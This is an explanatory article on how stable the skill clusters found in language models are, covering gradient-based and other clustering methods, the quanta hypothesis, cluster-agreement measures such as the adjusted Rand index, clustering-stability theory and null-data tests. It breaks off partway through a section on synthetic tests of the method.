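# How stable are the skill clusters found in language models?

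## How skills are clustered and which choices shape the result

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that make the tokens that really follow more probable. Predicting ordinary text well requires many abilities, such as closing brackets, continuing a numbered list, recalling a name or adding two numbers. Nobody programs these abilities into the model, and the training text doesn't label them.

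Researchers have tried to list language models' abilities by clustering. They collect thousands of individual predictions, use an algorithm to group them by what happens inside the model, and treat each group as a skill the model has learned. This involves at least seven choices, each with reasonable alternatives. Anyone who uses the resulting list to explain a model's performance, or to pick out behaviour for closer study, assumes that those alternatives would have produced much the same groups.

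Clustering starts with samples, each made up of one token y and the text x before it. If the model gives the correct token the probability p(y|x), its loss on that sample is −log p(y|x). With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased. Activations are the values of the network's internal units as it processes a passage. They vary from passage to passage, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

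### From text to clusters

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the gradient-based approach, with a procedure called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). Clustering by activations is older. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work that found 1,000 clusters in BERT, an earlier language model.

Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model in the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens from The Pile, a mixed text collection. The model has 19 million parameters, not counting those that translate tokens into vectors and back. From the test portion of The Pile, they took 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They reasoned that a model may have no mechanism for a prediction it gets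 wrong, and that an easy prediction is more likely to rest on a single skill.

They also dropped tokens that the model could predict by copying, namely those that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and in early experiments QDG had trouble clustering them together. This is a slight weakness in the method, since copying is among the best-documented abilities of language models. The loss limit also excluded all tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (roughly 3.5 to 7 nats), which account for most of the Pythia models' average loss.

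The researchers then represented each sample as a vector, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and the MLP layers, which process each position separately. They left out the weights that translate tokens into vectors and back, partly because these may carry more information about the input and output than about the computation in between, and the layer-normalisation weights, because these had seemed less informative in toy experiments. They used gradients based on the intuition that if a model relies on the same internal module for two predictions, changing that module's weights should affect both losses similarly. If it relies on different modules, the two gradients should hardly overlap.

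To compare two samples, QDG scales both gradients to length one and takes their dot product C_ij, which is the cosine of the angle between them. This discards the size of a gradient and keeps its direction. The procedure in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* then converts the cosine into an angular similarity:

Ĉ_ij = 1 − arccos(C_ij)/π

The value is 0 for gradients that point in opposite directions and 1 for gradients that point in the same direction. Gradients at right angles, which have no overlap, score 0.5, and those at 60 degrees score 0.67. Unrelated samples are therefore still linked fairly strongly in the resulting 10,000 by 10,000 similarity table, and any clusters have to stand out against that background.

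Spectral clustering divided the samples into 400 groups. Michaud and colleagues read through them and found many, though not all, coherent. In most clusters, the model predicts the same token each time, usually for the same reason. Others are more abstract, such as one in which the model continues a rising sequence of numbers and the correct answers are all different. The team repeated the analysis on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories, with a looser loss limit of one bit (0.69 nats). One cluster there consists of predictions of the word "time" after "Once upon a". They again asked for 400 clusters, although The Pile is more varied and includes program code, court opinions and medical papers, so the number apparently depended little on the data. They say the right number is unclear in advance, and they tried many values when they studied cluster sizes.

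### What the grouping algorithms do

In k-means, the simplest of the common algorithms, the researcher sets the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres at random, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Because the result depends on the starting positions, users commonly run it several times and keep the result with the tightest clusters. The algorithm returns k clusters even when the data has no natural groups. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) uses k-means in a typical way, choosing the k between 5 and 12 with the highest silhouette score (a measure of how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the next), with 10 random starts and a fixed seed. The fixed seed makes the run repeatable but doesn't show whether a different seed would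 produce the same clusters.

Spectral clustering treats the samples as nodes of a network, with their pairwise similarities as the weights of the links. It looks for a division into groups that cuts as little link weight as possible relative to the size of the groups. An exact search would take far too long, so the algorithm computes k eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix derived from the links. These give each sample k new coordinates, in which strongly linked samples lie close together. A simpler algorithm, k-means in the case of QDG, then groups the samples by these coordinates. QDG therefore needs k to be set in advance and has a random start. Changing k also changes the coordinates, so a run with 401 clusters may differ from a run with 400 by more than one extra split.

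Density-based algorithms do not require choosing the number of clusters, k, in advance. They look for dense regions of points separated by sparser ones, and can leave scattered points unclustered. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) applied one such algorithm, HDBSCAN, to curves that trace how each token's loss changes during training, and discarded the tokens that HDBSCAN marked as outliers.

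Gordon and colleagues also derived the number of clusters from the data. They linked each sample to its nearest neighbours, picked a sample at random, and ranked the others by how readily a random walk from it reaches them. They then cut the ranking at the point of lowest conductance, where the smallest share of links leads out of the group. They removed that group and started again, keeping only groups with low enough conductance, which gave 510 clusters. The choice of conductance threshold and number of neighbours still affects how fine the clusters are. The team found its results robust to reasonable changes in these settings, but warns that other settings could shift the boundaries between clusters.

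### The quanta hypothesis

There can be a correct number of clusters only if models learn separate skills. Michaud and colleagues conjectured that they do. Under their quanta hypothesis, many prediction problems break down into indivisible skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the more useful ones first. The hypothesis also assumes that how often each quantum is needed follows a power law, so the quantum of rank r is needed for a fraction p_r of samples proportional to r^−(α+1), for some α above zero.

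The attraction of the hypothesis is that it reconciles sudden learning of single skills with the smooth improvement that researchers observe as models grow. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the samples that use it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the average loss

L_n = a + (b − a) · Σ_{r>n} p_r ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

where the zeta function ζ(α+1) merely makes the shares add up to one. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the excess loss falls as a power of model size. The individual jumps disappear in the average.

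The derivation assumes that each sample relies on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such samples monogenic and those that draw on several quanta polygenic. To see which kind is common, they tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss drops at one particular model size, but for most it improves at several, which under the hypothesis means that most tokens are polygenic. QDG still assumes that each token belongs to exactly one cluster, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic".

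They also thought the riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete, since a smooth process might explain the gradual curves more simply than many hidden jumps. Even the sharp drops could be noise, which only several training runs at each size could rule out. They had treated the quanta as independent, but skills may form a dependency graph in which some require others. They called QDG "neither very principled nor scalable".

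*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still uses the simple version of the hypothesis, with one task per token, as a premise in arguing that more expressive model designs should improve faster with scale. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) treat quanta as discrete but no longer independent. In their account, one input may need several quanta, and a model can learn a quantum only after learning its prerequisites. Of the quanta it is ready to learn, the model tends to learn first the one with the highest ratio of demand (the share of inputs that need it) to difficulty, given what it can already do.

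In experiments on small logical tasks where some functions build on others, networks learned the component functions first when the training data included both kinds about equally often. When the data included the composite functions five times as often, networks learned most of the composites first, apparently by shortcuts, even though the functions themselves were the same. If language models behave similarly, two models could give the same answers but be made up of different skills, and it would be correct for their skill clusters to differ.

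### One cluster or several features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can assign one sample to several features. It is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a closing quotation mark in a novel, one feature might be active for the punctuation and another for the dialogue, whereas a clustering algorithm would put the sample in only one cluster. Gordon and colleagues caution that this difference matters when comparing their clusters with SAE features, because a token that several patterns explain may end up in the cluster for any one of them.

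In their theory, such mixtures are normal. They describe each sample by a susceptibility vector, which measures how strongly each attention head responds when that sample gets more weight in the data, and they show that this vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to many patterns in text. Samples that share one dominant pattern form a cluster. A sample with two patterns of similar strength would then lie between clusters, and a slight change of method could move it from one to the other.

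To handle polygenic samples, Kangaslahti and colleagues split the change in each token's loss during training into contributions from different directions in parameter space, then clustered the tokens separately for each direction. A token can thus belong to several clusters, one for each direction that matters to it. In a 40-million-parameter model of English, they set aside on average more than half of the 12,600 tokens for each direction because movement in that direction had raised the loss on them.

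### The choices in question

QDG and the susceptibility method both yield lists of skills for small Pythia models, by quite different routes.

| Choice | Michaud and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10,000 tokens with loss below 0.1 nats, copying excluded | 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of The Pile |
| Layers or parameters | Weights in attention and MLP layers | Attention heads |
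| Similarity measure | Angle between gradients, for all pairs | Distance between standardised susceptibility vectors, for nearest neighbours |
| Number of clusters | 400, set in advance | 510, found by the algorithm |
| Clustering seed | Random start of k-means | Random samples from which each search begins |
| Training seed | One trained model | One trained model |
| Model size | 19 million parameters, without embeddings | 14 million parameters |

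Mayee Chen and colleagues used another method in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023). They represented each sample by its losses over ten training runs, then clustered the samples with k-means. Because published studies differ in so many choices at once, a mismatch between two lists of skills cannot be traced to any one choice. Finding the cause requires experiments that vary one choice and keep the others fixed.

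A change in the result also means different things in different rows. The clustering seed doesn't affect the model, so any change it causes comes from the method. A new training seed or a larger size gives a different model, which may have learned different skills. The choice of layers and similarity measure falls between these cases, because two parts of one network may hold different information about the same prediction.

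### Three readings of a cluster

One reading is that the clusters are discrete skills that exist in the model whether or not anyone looks for them. The quanta hypothesis is the clearest statement of this view. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue similarly, treating a sudden improvement during training as a sign of a naturally discrete category that the model either knows or does not. On this reading, there is a correct list of skills, and disagreement between two clusterings of the same model is measurement error.

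A second possibility is that a model's ways of making predictions form a continuum, which the clustering algorithm divides at arbitrary points that depend on its settings. The clusters could still look coherent to a reader, because neighbours on a continuum resemble each other. Convincing examples are therefore weak evidence that the skills are discrete.

Others ask only that a grouping be useful. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cluster the examples of a task by how much each connection in the network contributes to the output. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about differences in mechanism, to be tested afterwards. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used gradient clusters as training labels for a mathematics dataset whose natural divisions were unknown. Models of several sizes trained this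 way did better than models with standard training when given multiple attempts at a problem. A quite different clustering might have worked as well, but that isn't an objection if a grouping only needs to be useful.

Some of a model's skills may be discrete and others not. This would also fit the loss curves that Michaud and colleagues collected, a few of which have one sharp drop while most do not.

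## How agreement between clusterings is measured, and what theory says stability proves

If a model's skills are discrete, clustering the same samples again with one setting changed should return much the same groups. Checking this requires a measure of agreement that doesn't rely on cluster labels, because cluster 17 in one run needn't correspond to cluster 17 in the next. The usual solution is to count the pairs of samples that are in the same cluster in both clusterings or in different clusters in both.

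### Measures of agreement

The Rand index is the share of sample pairs that two clusterings either both group together or both separate. It is nearly useless when there are many clusters, because even unrelated clusterings separate almost every pair. For example, if two unrelated clusterings each divide 10,000 samples into 400 equal groups, their Rand index is about 0.995. *Comparing partitions* (Hubert and Arabie, 1985) proposed the correction that most researchers now use, the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

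Let N be the number of pairs of samples, P the number that the first clustering joins, Q the number that the second joins, and T the number that both join. Shuffling the samples at random among clusters of the same sizes would give T an average value of PQ/N. The ARI subtracts this from the observed T and divides by the largest difference possible:

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

Identical clusterings score 1, and shuffled ones score 0 on average. Negative scores mean less agreement than chance would give.

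Take 12 samples, which form 66 pairs. Clustering A has two groups of 6. Each group contains 15 pairs, so P = 30. Clustering B splits each of A's groups into two groups of 3, with 3 pairs in each, so Q = 12. A also joins every pair that B joins, so T = 12. The chance value is 30 × 12 / 66 ≈ 5.45, which gives

ARI = (12 − 5.45) / (21 − 5.45) ≈ 0.42

B scores less than half the maximum even though it only subdivides A's groups. Clustering C also has four groups of 3, but each contains two samples from one of A's groups and one from the other. Only one pair in each group of C lies within a group of A, so T = 4 and the ARI is about −0.09, slightly worse than chance.

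The same thing happens at a realistic scale. If 10,000 samples form 100 equal clusters and each cluster splits into four equal parts, the ARI between the 100 clusters and the 400 is about 0.39, even though the nesting is perfect. A researcher who got 0.39 from runs with k = 100 and k = 400 could not tell from that number whether the finer clusters subdivided the coarser ones or partly cut across them.

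Other measures come from information theory. The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits needed to specify a random sample's cluster in A, which is 1 bit for two equal clusters and 2 bits for four. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average number of bits still needed when the sample's cluster in B is known. Mutual information is the difference, H(A) − H(A|B). It tends to rise with the number of clusters even when the clusterings are unrelated, so adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the value expected by chance, much as the ARI does. Variation of information, H(A|B) + H(B|A), is a distance that is 0 for identical clusterings and larger for those that agree less.

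*Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) sets out the properties of this family of measures. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) notes that users often reported both ARI and AMI because they had little guidance on choosing between them. It recommends ARI when the reference clustering has large clusters of equal size, and AMI when the reference clustering is unbalanced and includes small clusters.

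Nesting needs a measure that treats the two clusterings differently. One candidate is homogeneity, 1 − H(A|B)/H(A), which equals 1 when every cluster of B lies wholly inside a cluster of A. The example gives these values, with AMI scaled by the average of the two entropies:

| Measure | A and B (nested) | A and C (mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| ARI | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| AMI | 0.60 | −0.13 |
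| Variation of information, in bits | 1.00 | 2.84 |
| Homogeneity | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Adjusted Wallace index, from finer to coarser | 1.00 | −0.22 |

Homogeneity has no correction for chance. Four random groups of 3 would have a homogeneity of 0.25 on average, and 12 groups of one sample each would score a perfect 1 whatever A looked like. A very fine clustering can therefore appear to nest inside anything. The adjusted Wallace index avoids this. It starts from T/Q, the share of pairs joined in the finer clustering that the coarser one joins too, and corrects it for chance:

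(NT − PQ) / (Q(N − P))

*Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2022) shows that the ARI is the harmonic mean of this index and its counterpart in the other direction. For A and B, the two values are 1 and 0.27. The ARI of 0.42 therefore combines perfect nesting with a difference in granularity, and reporting the two values separately distinguishes them.

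Warrens and van der Hoef also show that large clusters dominate the ARI, because the number of pairs in a cluster grows with the square of its size. In one of their examples, a k-means clustering of 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* is compared with eight known classes. The largest class holds 43% of the proteins but 67% of the pairs that share a class. By the formula above, the ARI is 0.73, even though k-means returned only four clusters. It grouped 34 of the 35 proteins in one class with another class, and it split up the two smallest classes, which have two proteins each. Skill clusters probably vary in size at least as much, if some skills are needed far more often than others. The overall ARI could then be high even if most of the small clusters had changed completely, so agreement is worth reporting for each cluster.

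The chance correction assumes that random clusterings would have the same cluster sizes as the real ones. But k-means fixes only the number of clusters, and their sizes can differ widely between runs, so a score of zero is only a rough baseline for chance agreement.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

If one clustering method were clearly the correct one, disagreement between methods would matter less. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave a formal reason to doubt that such a method exists. The theorem concerns functions that take the distances between a set of points, and nothing else, and return a division of the points into clusters. Kleinberg considered three properties that such a function might have:

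- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: if points in the same cluster move closer together, and points in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

No function has all three properties. Suppose one did. Richness means that the function puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances, d₁, and puts all the points in one cluster for another set, d₂. If we multiply d₂ by a number large enough that every distance exceeds the corresponding distance in d₁, scale invariance means that the function still returns one cluster. But every distance in d₁ is between points in different clusters, so consistency allows us to increase them all to these same enlarged distances without changing the clustering.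 The function would then have to return both one cluster and a separate cluster for every point, which is a contradiction.

A clustering method can have any two of the properties. Single linkage, which joins the closest points first and works outwards, can have each pair, depending on when it stops. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it lacks only richness, because it can never return any other number. If it stops at a fixed distance, it lacks only scale invariance, because measuring in different units changes the result. If it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it lacks only consistency.

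Some critics reject the properties themselves, as in the blog post *why i dont buy clustering axioms* (2009). Consistency is the easiest to doubt. If the points of one loose cluster contract into two tight knots and no distance within the cluster grows, consistency requires the method to keep them as one cluster, although most people would now see two. A weaker version of consistency would let clusters break up in such cases. This alone does not remove the contradiction, because single points cannot break up any further and the argument above still applies. The contradiction does disappear if richness also no longer requires the division into single points, which nobody wants from a clustering method.

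The three properties are also compatible if k, the number of clusters, is fixed. Richness then covers only divisions into k clusters, and single linkage that stops at k clusters has all three. K-means still fails consistency, because when the points in a large cluster contract into two tight groups, splitting that cluster and merging two others can reduce the total squared distance. Ben-David and Ackerman applied similar axioms to measures that score a given clustering. Those axioms are compatible, because a measure can give good scores to several clusterings of the same data without having to pick one.

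The theorem has limited practical consequences for skill clusters. QDG gives up richness when the user asks for 400 clusters, and a method with an absolute density threshold gives up scale invariance. Neither choice makes the groups arbitrary, and most sensible methods will find the same groups where they are far apart. But the theorem does mean that a list of skills can't be defended by claiming it came from a neutral method.

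### What stability can and can't detect

Since no method is neutral, many researchers judge a clustering by its stability. They draw several data sets from the same source, cluster each one, and measure how much the results differ. With S and S′ as two such data sets of n points, C_k as the clustering into k groups, and d as a distance between clusterings, the instability is the expected distance

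Instab(k, n) = E[d(C_k(S), C_k(S′))]

A common rule is to choose the k with the lowest instability. For example, if the data form four round clusters at the corners of a square, k = 4 is the only choice that gives the same answer every time. At k = 2, the algorithm can merge the clusters into a left and a right pair or into a top and a bottom pair, and chance differences in the data decide which. At k = 5, it must split one of the four clusters, and chance also decides which one.

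*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this intuition depends on the symmetry of the square. The paper covers algorithms that minimise an objective, such as the mean squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre in k-means, and assumes that the algorithm always finds the minimum. If a single clustering minimises the objective on the full distribution, the instability falls to zero as the amount of data grows. If the distribution has a symmetry that turns one best clustering into a different, equally good one, the instability stays above zero. Neither condition is about whether k is correct.

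One of their examples is one-dimensional. The points lie evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, so there are naturally two clusters. At k = 3, k-means has to split one of the intervals. If a share w of the points lies in the left-hand interval, the mean squared distance to the nearest centre is 1/3 + w when k-means splits the right-hand interval and 1/3 + (1 − w) when it splits the left. At w = 0.5 these are equal, so half of all data sets lead to one solution and half to the other, and the ARI between the two solutions is only 0.47. At w = 0.49, splitting the right-hand interval gives a slightly smaller distance. With enough data, k-means then becomes perfectly stable at k = 3, even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

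The closer two splits are in objective value, the more data it takes to choose the better one consistently. By a normal approximation, a data set of 100 points from the 49:51 distribution would lead to the split with the worse objective value about 45% of the time. With 10,000 points, the number of samples in the original QDG experiment, this falls to about 10%, and with 100,000 it is practically zero. So a larger data set can make a clustering more stable without making it more correct.

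The same paper gives an even more extreme case, in which points are spread evenly along a single interval. The data have no clusters, but for every k there is exactly one best solution, k segments of equal length, so k-means is stable at every k. This is the simplest form of the continuum reading of skill clusters, and a stability test on a large enough data set would not detect the absence of clusters.

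The reverse failure, instability at the right k, occurs when clusters have shapes that k-means cannot represent. For example, a dense disc of points with a ring around it has two clusters, but k-means at k = 2 always divides the plane with a straight line. Because the figure looks the same from every angle, the best line can be rotated to any angle without making the split worse, so the result changes from one data set to the next.

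Ben-David and colleagues proved similar results for spectral clustering, the algorithm that QDG uses. Their smallest example is a network of four points linked in a square. Two eigenvectors of its graph Laplacian have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is an equally valid coordinate. The mixture determines which neighbour the algorithm pairs each corner with. Real networks are rarely perfectly symmetric, but nearly equal eigenvalues have much the same effect, because small changes in the data then determine which eigenvectors the algorithm finds.

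They concluded that stability is generally the wrong tool for choosing k, and that its successes are exceptions. Part of the case against stability assumed that k-means always finds the best solution. In practice, k-means starts from random centres and often stops at a solution that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists. Von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, argued that this apparent defect makes stability more useful. If the clusters are well separated and each receives at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. With the right k, each cluster keeps one centre and the result is stable. With one centre too many, the extra centre lands in different clusters on different runs, so the result is unstable.

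*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), an overview of the theory up to then, presents a proof for two well-separated bell-shaped clusters on a line. K-means is stable there at k = 2. At k = 3 it is unstable, because it splits one cluster in about half of runs and the other cluster in the rest. The proof requires k-means to start by picking more candidate centres than necessary, discarding those that attract few points, and then keeping candidates that lie far apart. Purely random starting centres could leave a cluster without a centre and cause instability even at the right k.

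When k is too small, there is no general rule for whether the clusters will be stable, so a list of skills that is too coarse could look either stable or unstable. Von Luxburg gives the example of three round clusters at three corners of a rectangle, with k = 2. When the clusters are equally large, k-means nearly always merges the same two. When one of the two diagonally opposite clusters holds 60% of the points, k-means sometimes merges the third cluster with that large one and sometimes with the other.

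von Luxburg distinguishes jittering from jumping. Jittering means that the boundaries of one solution shift a little because the data sets differ, so that only points near a boundary change cluster. Jumping means that the algorithm ends in a different solution altogether, usually because it started elsewhere. Von Luxburg expects jumping to have the larger effect in practice. For skill clusters, changing only the clustering seed on a fixed set of samples isolates jumping, while drawing new tokens from the same text adds jittering. A study that changes both at once can't separate them.

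Instability is more informative than stability. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved an upper bound on instability that depends on how many points lie close to the boundaries of the best clustering. So if a clustering is unstable despite a large data set and a good optimiser, many points must lie near the boundaries, which suggests that the boundaries cut through dense regions. But for some distributions, a clustering is stable even though its boundaries run through dense regions, because the centres vary only in directions that leave the boundaries in place. Von Luxburg thinks such cases are artificial and that stable boundaries usually run through sparse regions. Whether they do depends on the data, as the evenly filled interval shows, and nobody knows which kind of distribution the gradients of a language model have.

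The theory is also less helpful for the large numbers of clusters that skill researchers use. Von Luxburg writes that the interpretation of the theorems holds when the true number of clusters is around 10, but not when it is around 100. With many clusters, each boundary contributes too little to the total for one misplaced boundary to be noticeable, and random starting points are more likely to miss some clusters. She calls the question of whether a data set contains 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless". The same caution applies to using stability to show that a model has 400 skills rather than 420, though this leaves open whether particular clusters persist.

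Researchers who have only one data set usually measure stability by taking random subsets of it or adding noise. If they change the data too little, the clusterings will agree whatever the structure, and if they change it too much, they may destroy the structure. Raw instability also tends to grow with the number of clusters, k, even in data without clusters, so comparing different values of k requires a correction. Some researchers divide raw instability by the instability of randomly permuted labels, and others by that of data without clusters. In 2010, von Luxburg knew of no thorough comparison of these procedures.

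### Comparison with null data

Permuted labels make a poor baseline for judging whether clusters exist, because k-means produces compact groups from any cloud of points. For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, and their variance is 1/12. K-means with k = 2 splits them in the middle and reduces the average variance within clusters to 1/48, a quarter of the original. With k = 10, it falls to a hundredth of the original. A random division into two groups leaves the variance within groups unchanged. The silhouette score averages about 0.63 for the two halves and about 0 for the random groups.

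A score of 0.63 shows only that k-means did what it was designed to do, even though it beats the random baseline by a wide margin and would persuade many readers that there were two clusters. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* compares its mathematical reasoning clusters with random partitions, so the same objection applies to that test. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a structureless cloud would have a silhouette score much lower than 0.63, but k-means would still do better than random groups. The fair comparison is with null data, which has no clusters and goes through the same procedure, including the same search for a good k.

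The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced, applies this idea to the spread within clusters. Let W(k) be the total spread within clusters when the algorithm returns k of them. W(k) tends to fall as k rises, whether or not the data has clusters, so a low value proves little. The gap statistic compares its logarithm with the average logarithm for null data:

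Gap(k) = E*[log W(k)] − log W(k)

The null data is usually a set of points spread evenly over a box with the same extent as the real data. A large gap means the real clusters are tighter than those the algorithm finds in the box. On the evenly filled interval, the real and null data have the same distribution, so the gap is close to zero at every k. Tibshirani and colleagues recommend the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap at k + 1 minus that gap's standard error. This rule can return k = 1, unlike the silhouette score, which needs a neighbouring cluster for comparison.

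The number of clusters reported also depends on the rule for reading the curve. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, lists five rules. It includes an invented curve with its first local peak at k = 3 and its highest point at k = 6, so one reasonable user could report three clusters and another six. By default, the software also measures spread with unsquared distances, although the statistic's inventors proposed squared ones. Users noticed the discrepancy only in 2016.

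*Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (Tibshirani and Walther, 2005) proposes a measure of how well clusters carry over to new data. The researcher splits the data into a training half and a test half, clusters each into k groups, and then uses the training centres to assign the test points to clusters a second time. For each of the test half's own clusters, the researcher calculates the share of pairs of points that are also together in the second assignment. Prediction strength is the lowest of these shares. Tibshirani and Walther suggest choosing the largest k for which prediction strength exceeds 0.8 or 0.9.

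Tibshirani and Walther take the lowest share because an average can hide failures. If an algorithm produces one cluster too many and splits a different cluster each time, the others still match, and the average agreement stays near (k − 1)/k. At k = 400 that would be 0.9975. The minimum detects the bad cluster, but it is a severe standard for a list of several hundred skills, because one unstable cluster would fail the whole list. Reporting all the shares would be more informative than reporting only the average or the minimum. Tibshirani and Walther also define a prediction strength for single points, which is low for points between two clusters. For skill clusters, it could identify tokens that rely on several skills.

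When Tibshirani and Walther tried prediction strength on gene-activity data from 85 breast cancer patients, hierarchical clustering gave strengths of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34 at k = 2, 3 and 4. An earlier study had described at least four types of tumour in these patients. Tibshirani and Walther offered the example only as an illustration, because their genes and algorithm differed slightly from the earlier study's. Prediction strength is still a form of stability, so it can be high even when the data have no real clusters. On the evenly filled interval, the centres from the two halves would agree more closely as the data grew, and the strength would approach 1 at every k.

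Cancer research also provides the clearest example of apparent stability without clusters. Consensus clustering, a popular method there, clusters many random subsets of the patients and records how often each pair of patients ends up together. If nearly every pair is together almost always or almost never, the clusters look stable. Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues (2014) applied the method to about 300 simulated points that filled a disc evenly, running k-means on 250 subsets that each contained 80% of the points. The results showed convincing clusters at k = 2, 3 and 4, and the apparent stability improved further at 7 and 8. On an evenly filled square, the clearest result was at k = 4, probably because one cluster formed around each corner.

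No real data looks like an even disc, so the team also built null data with the same correlations between genes as a real set of brain tumours, for which researchers had reported four subtypes. Correlations stretch a cloud of points in some directions, which makes it easier to divide the same way each time. On this null data, consensus clustering at k = 4 gave clusters as crisp as those in the real tumours. The crispness of the tumour clusters was therefore no evidence for the four subtypes, though this result did not refute them, and other measures did find more structure in the real data than in the null data. The team proposed a new score based on the share of pairs that are clustered together only some of the time, where a low share indicates stable clusters.

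John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, found that this score was also biased. On data with a single cluster, it improved steadily as k rose and pointed to k = 10, the largest value they tried. They therefore computed the score for many null data sets with the same gene correlations as the real data and measured, separately for each k, how often the null data did as well as the real data. They applied this test to seven published data sets. In two of them, one of lupus patients and one of breast cancers, the original studies had reported seven subtypes, but no value of k gave a significant result. The lowest p-values were 0.15 and 0.27. The test did support the four subtypes of brain tumour, with a p-value of 0.0006 at k = 4.

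What such a test can show depends on the choice of null data. John and colleagues found that the gap statistic kept rising with k on the gene data sets they examined, regardless of structure, and judged it poorly suited to such complex data. Their own null hypothesis is that the data forms one bell-shaped cloud with the observed correlations. A curved or lopsided continuum isn't bell-shaped either, so a significant result doesn't prove that there are separate groups. In language models, gradients might well group by token, as they do in most QDG clusters, even if the model had no discrete skills. Null data that keeps the correlations between gradients but removes the link to particular tokens would make such clusters look significant. A stricter test would keep the grouping by token in the null data and check whether the clustering finds anything beyond it.

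## Tests on data whose skills are known in advance

Null data shows what a clustering procedure returns when there are no skills to find. The opposite test, which measures accuracy rather than stability, is to build known skills into the data, train a model on it, and count how many of those skills the procedure recovers.

### Gradient clusters on a task with 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues tested QDG, their gradient-based method, on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. The first part contains the control bits, exactly one of which is on, and the position of that bit gives the subtask. The second part contains the task bits. Each subtask uses its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of bits in that subset are on and 0 otherwise.

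Suppose there are three subtasks and eight task bits. Subtask 2 uses the second and seventh task bits. In the input 010 11001010, the second control bit is on, so only those two task bits matter. Both are 1, so the answer is 0. If subtask 1 uses the first and fourth task bits, the input 100 11001010 has the answer 1, even though its task bits are the same. Nobody tells the network which bits matter, so it has to learn them for each subtask.

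The experiment had 500 subtasks, each using three of 100 task bits. The r-th most common subtask had a frequency proportional to r^−1.4, so the tenth was about 25 times rarer than the first. Michaud and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer, then ran QDG on 10,000 samples on which its loss was close to zero.

On average, gradients were more similar within subtasks than between them. The cluster sizes were less accurate. Size was built to fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.4, but the clusters gave an exponent of about −1.1. This makes the tenth largest cluster about 13 times smaller than the largest, instead of 25 times. QDG therefore made the groups more even than they really were, presumably by splitting common subtasks or merging rare ones. The team reported no agreement score, such as the ARI, that would show which of these happened.

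Rare subtasks would be hard for any method. At these frequencies, 10,000 random samples would include about 3,450 from the most common subtask, five or six from the hundredth most common and, on average, less than one from the rarest.

In another respect, the test was easy, because the team used the gradients of all the network's weights, including those attached to the control bits. A weight attached to an input that is off has a gradient of zero, so the gradient identifies the subtask whatever the network computes. For language models, the team left out the closest equivalent, the weights that translate tokens into vectors. The similarity within subtasks is therefore weak evidence that gradients reflect shared mechanisms rather than shared inputs.

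### Why the slope depends on the number of clusters

To study the error in the slope, Michaud and colleagues replaced the gradients with simulated points. They used 1,000 subtasks and gave the subtask of rank r 1,000/r^a points, rounded down. Each subtask had a random centre in d dimensions, with its points scattered around it in a Gaussian cloud of width σ. They ran spectral clustering on these points for d between 30 and 1,000, σ between 0 and 2, and k between 100 and 500.

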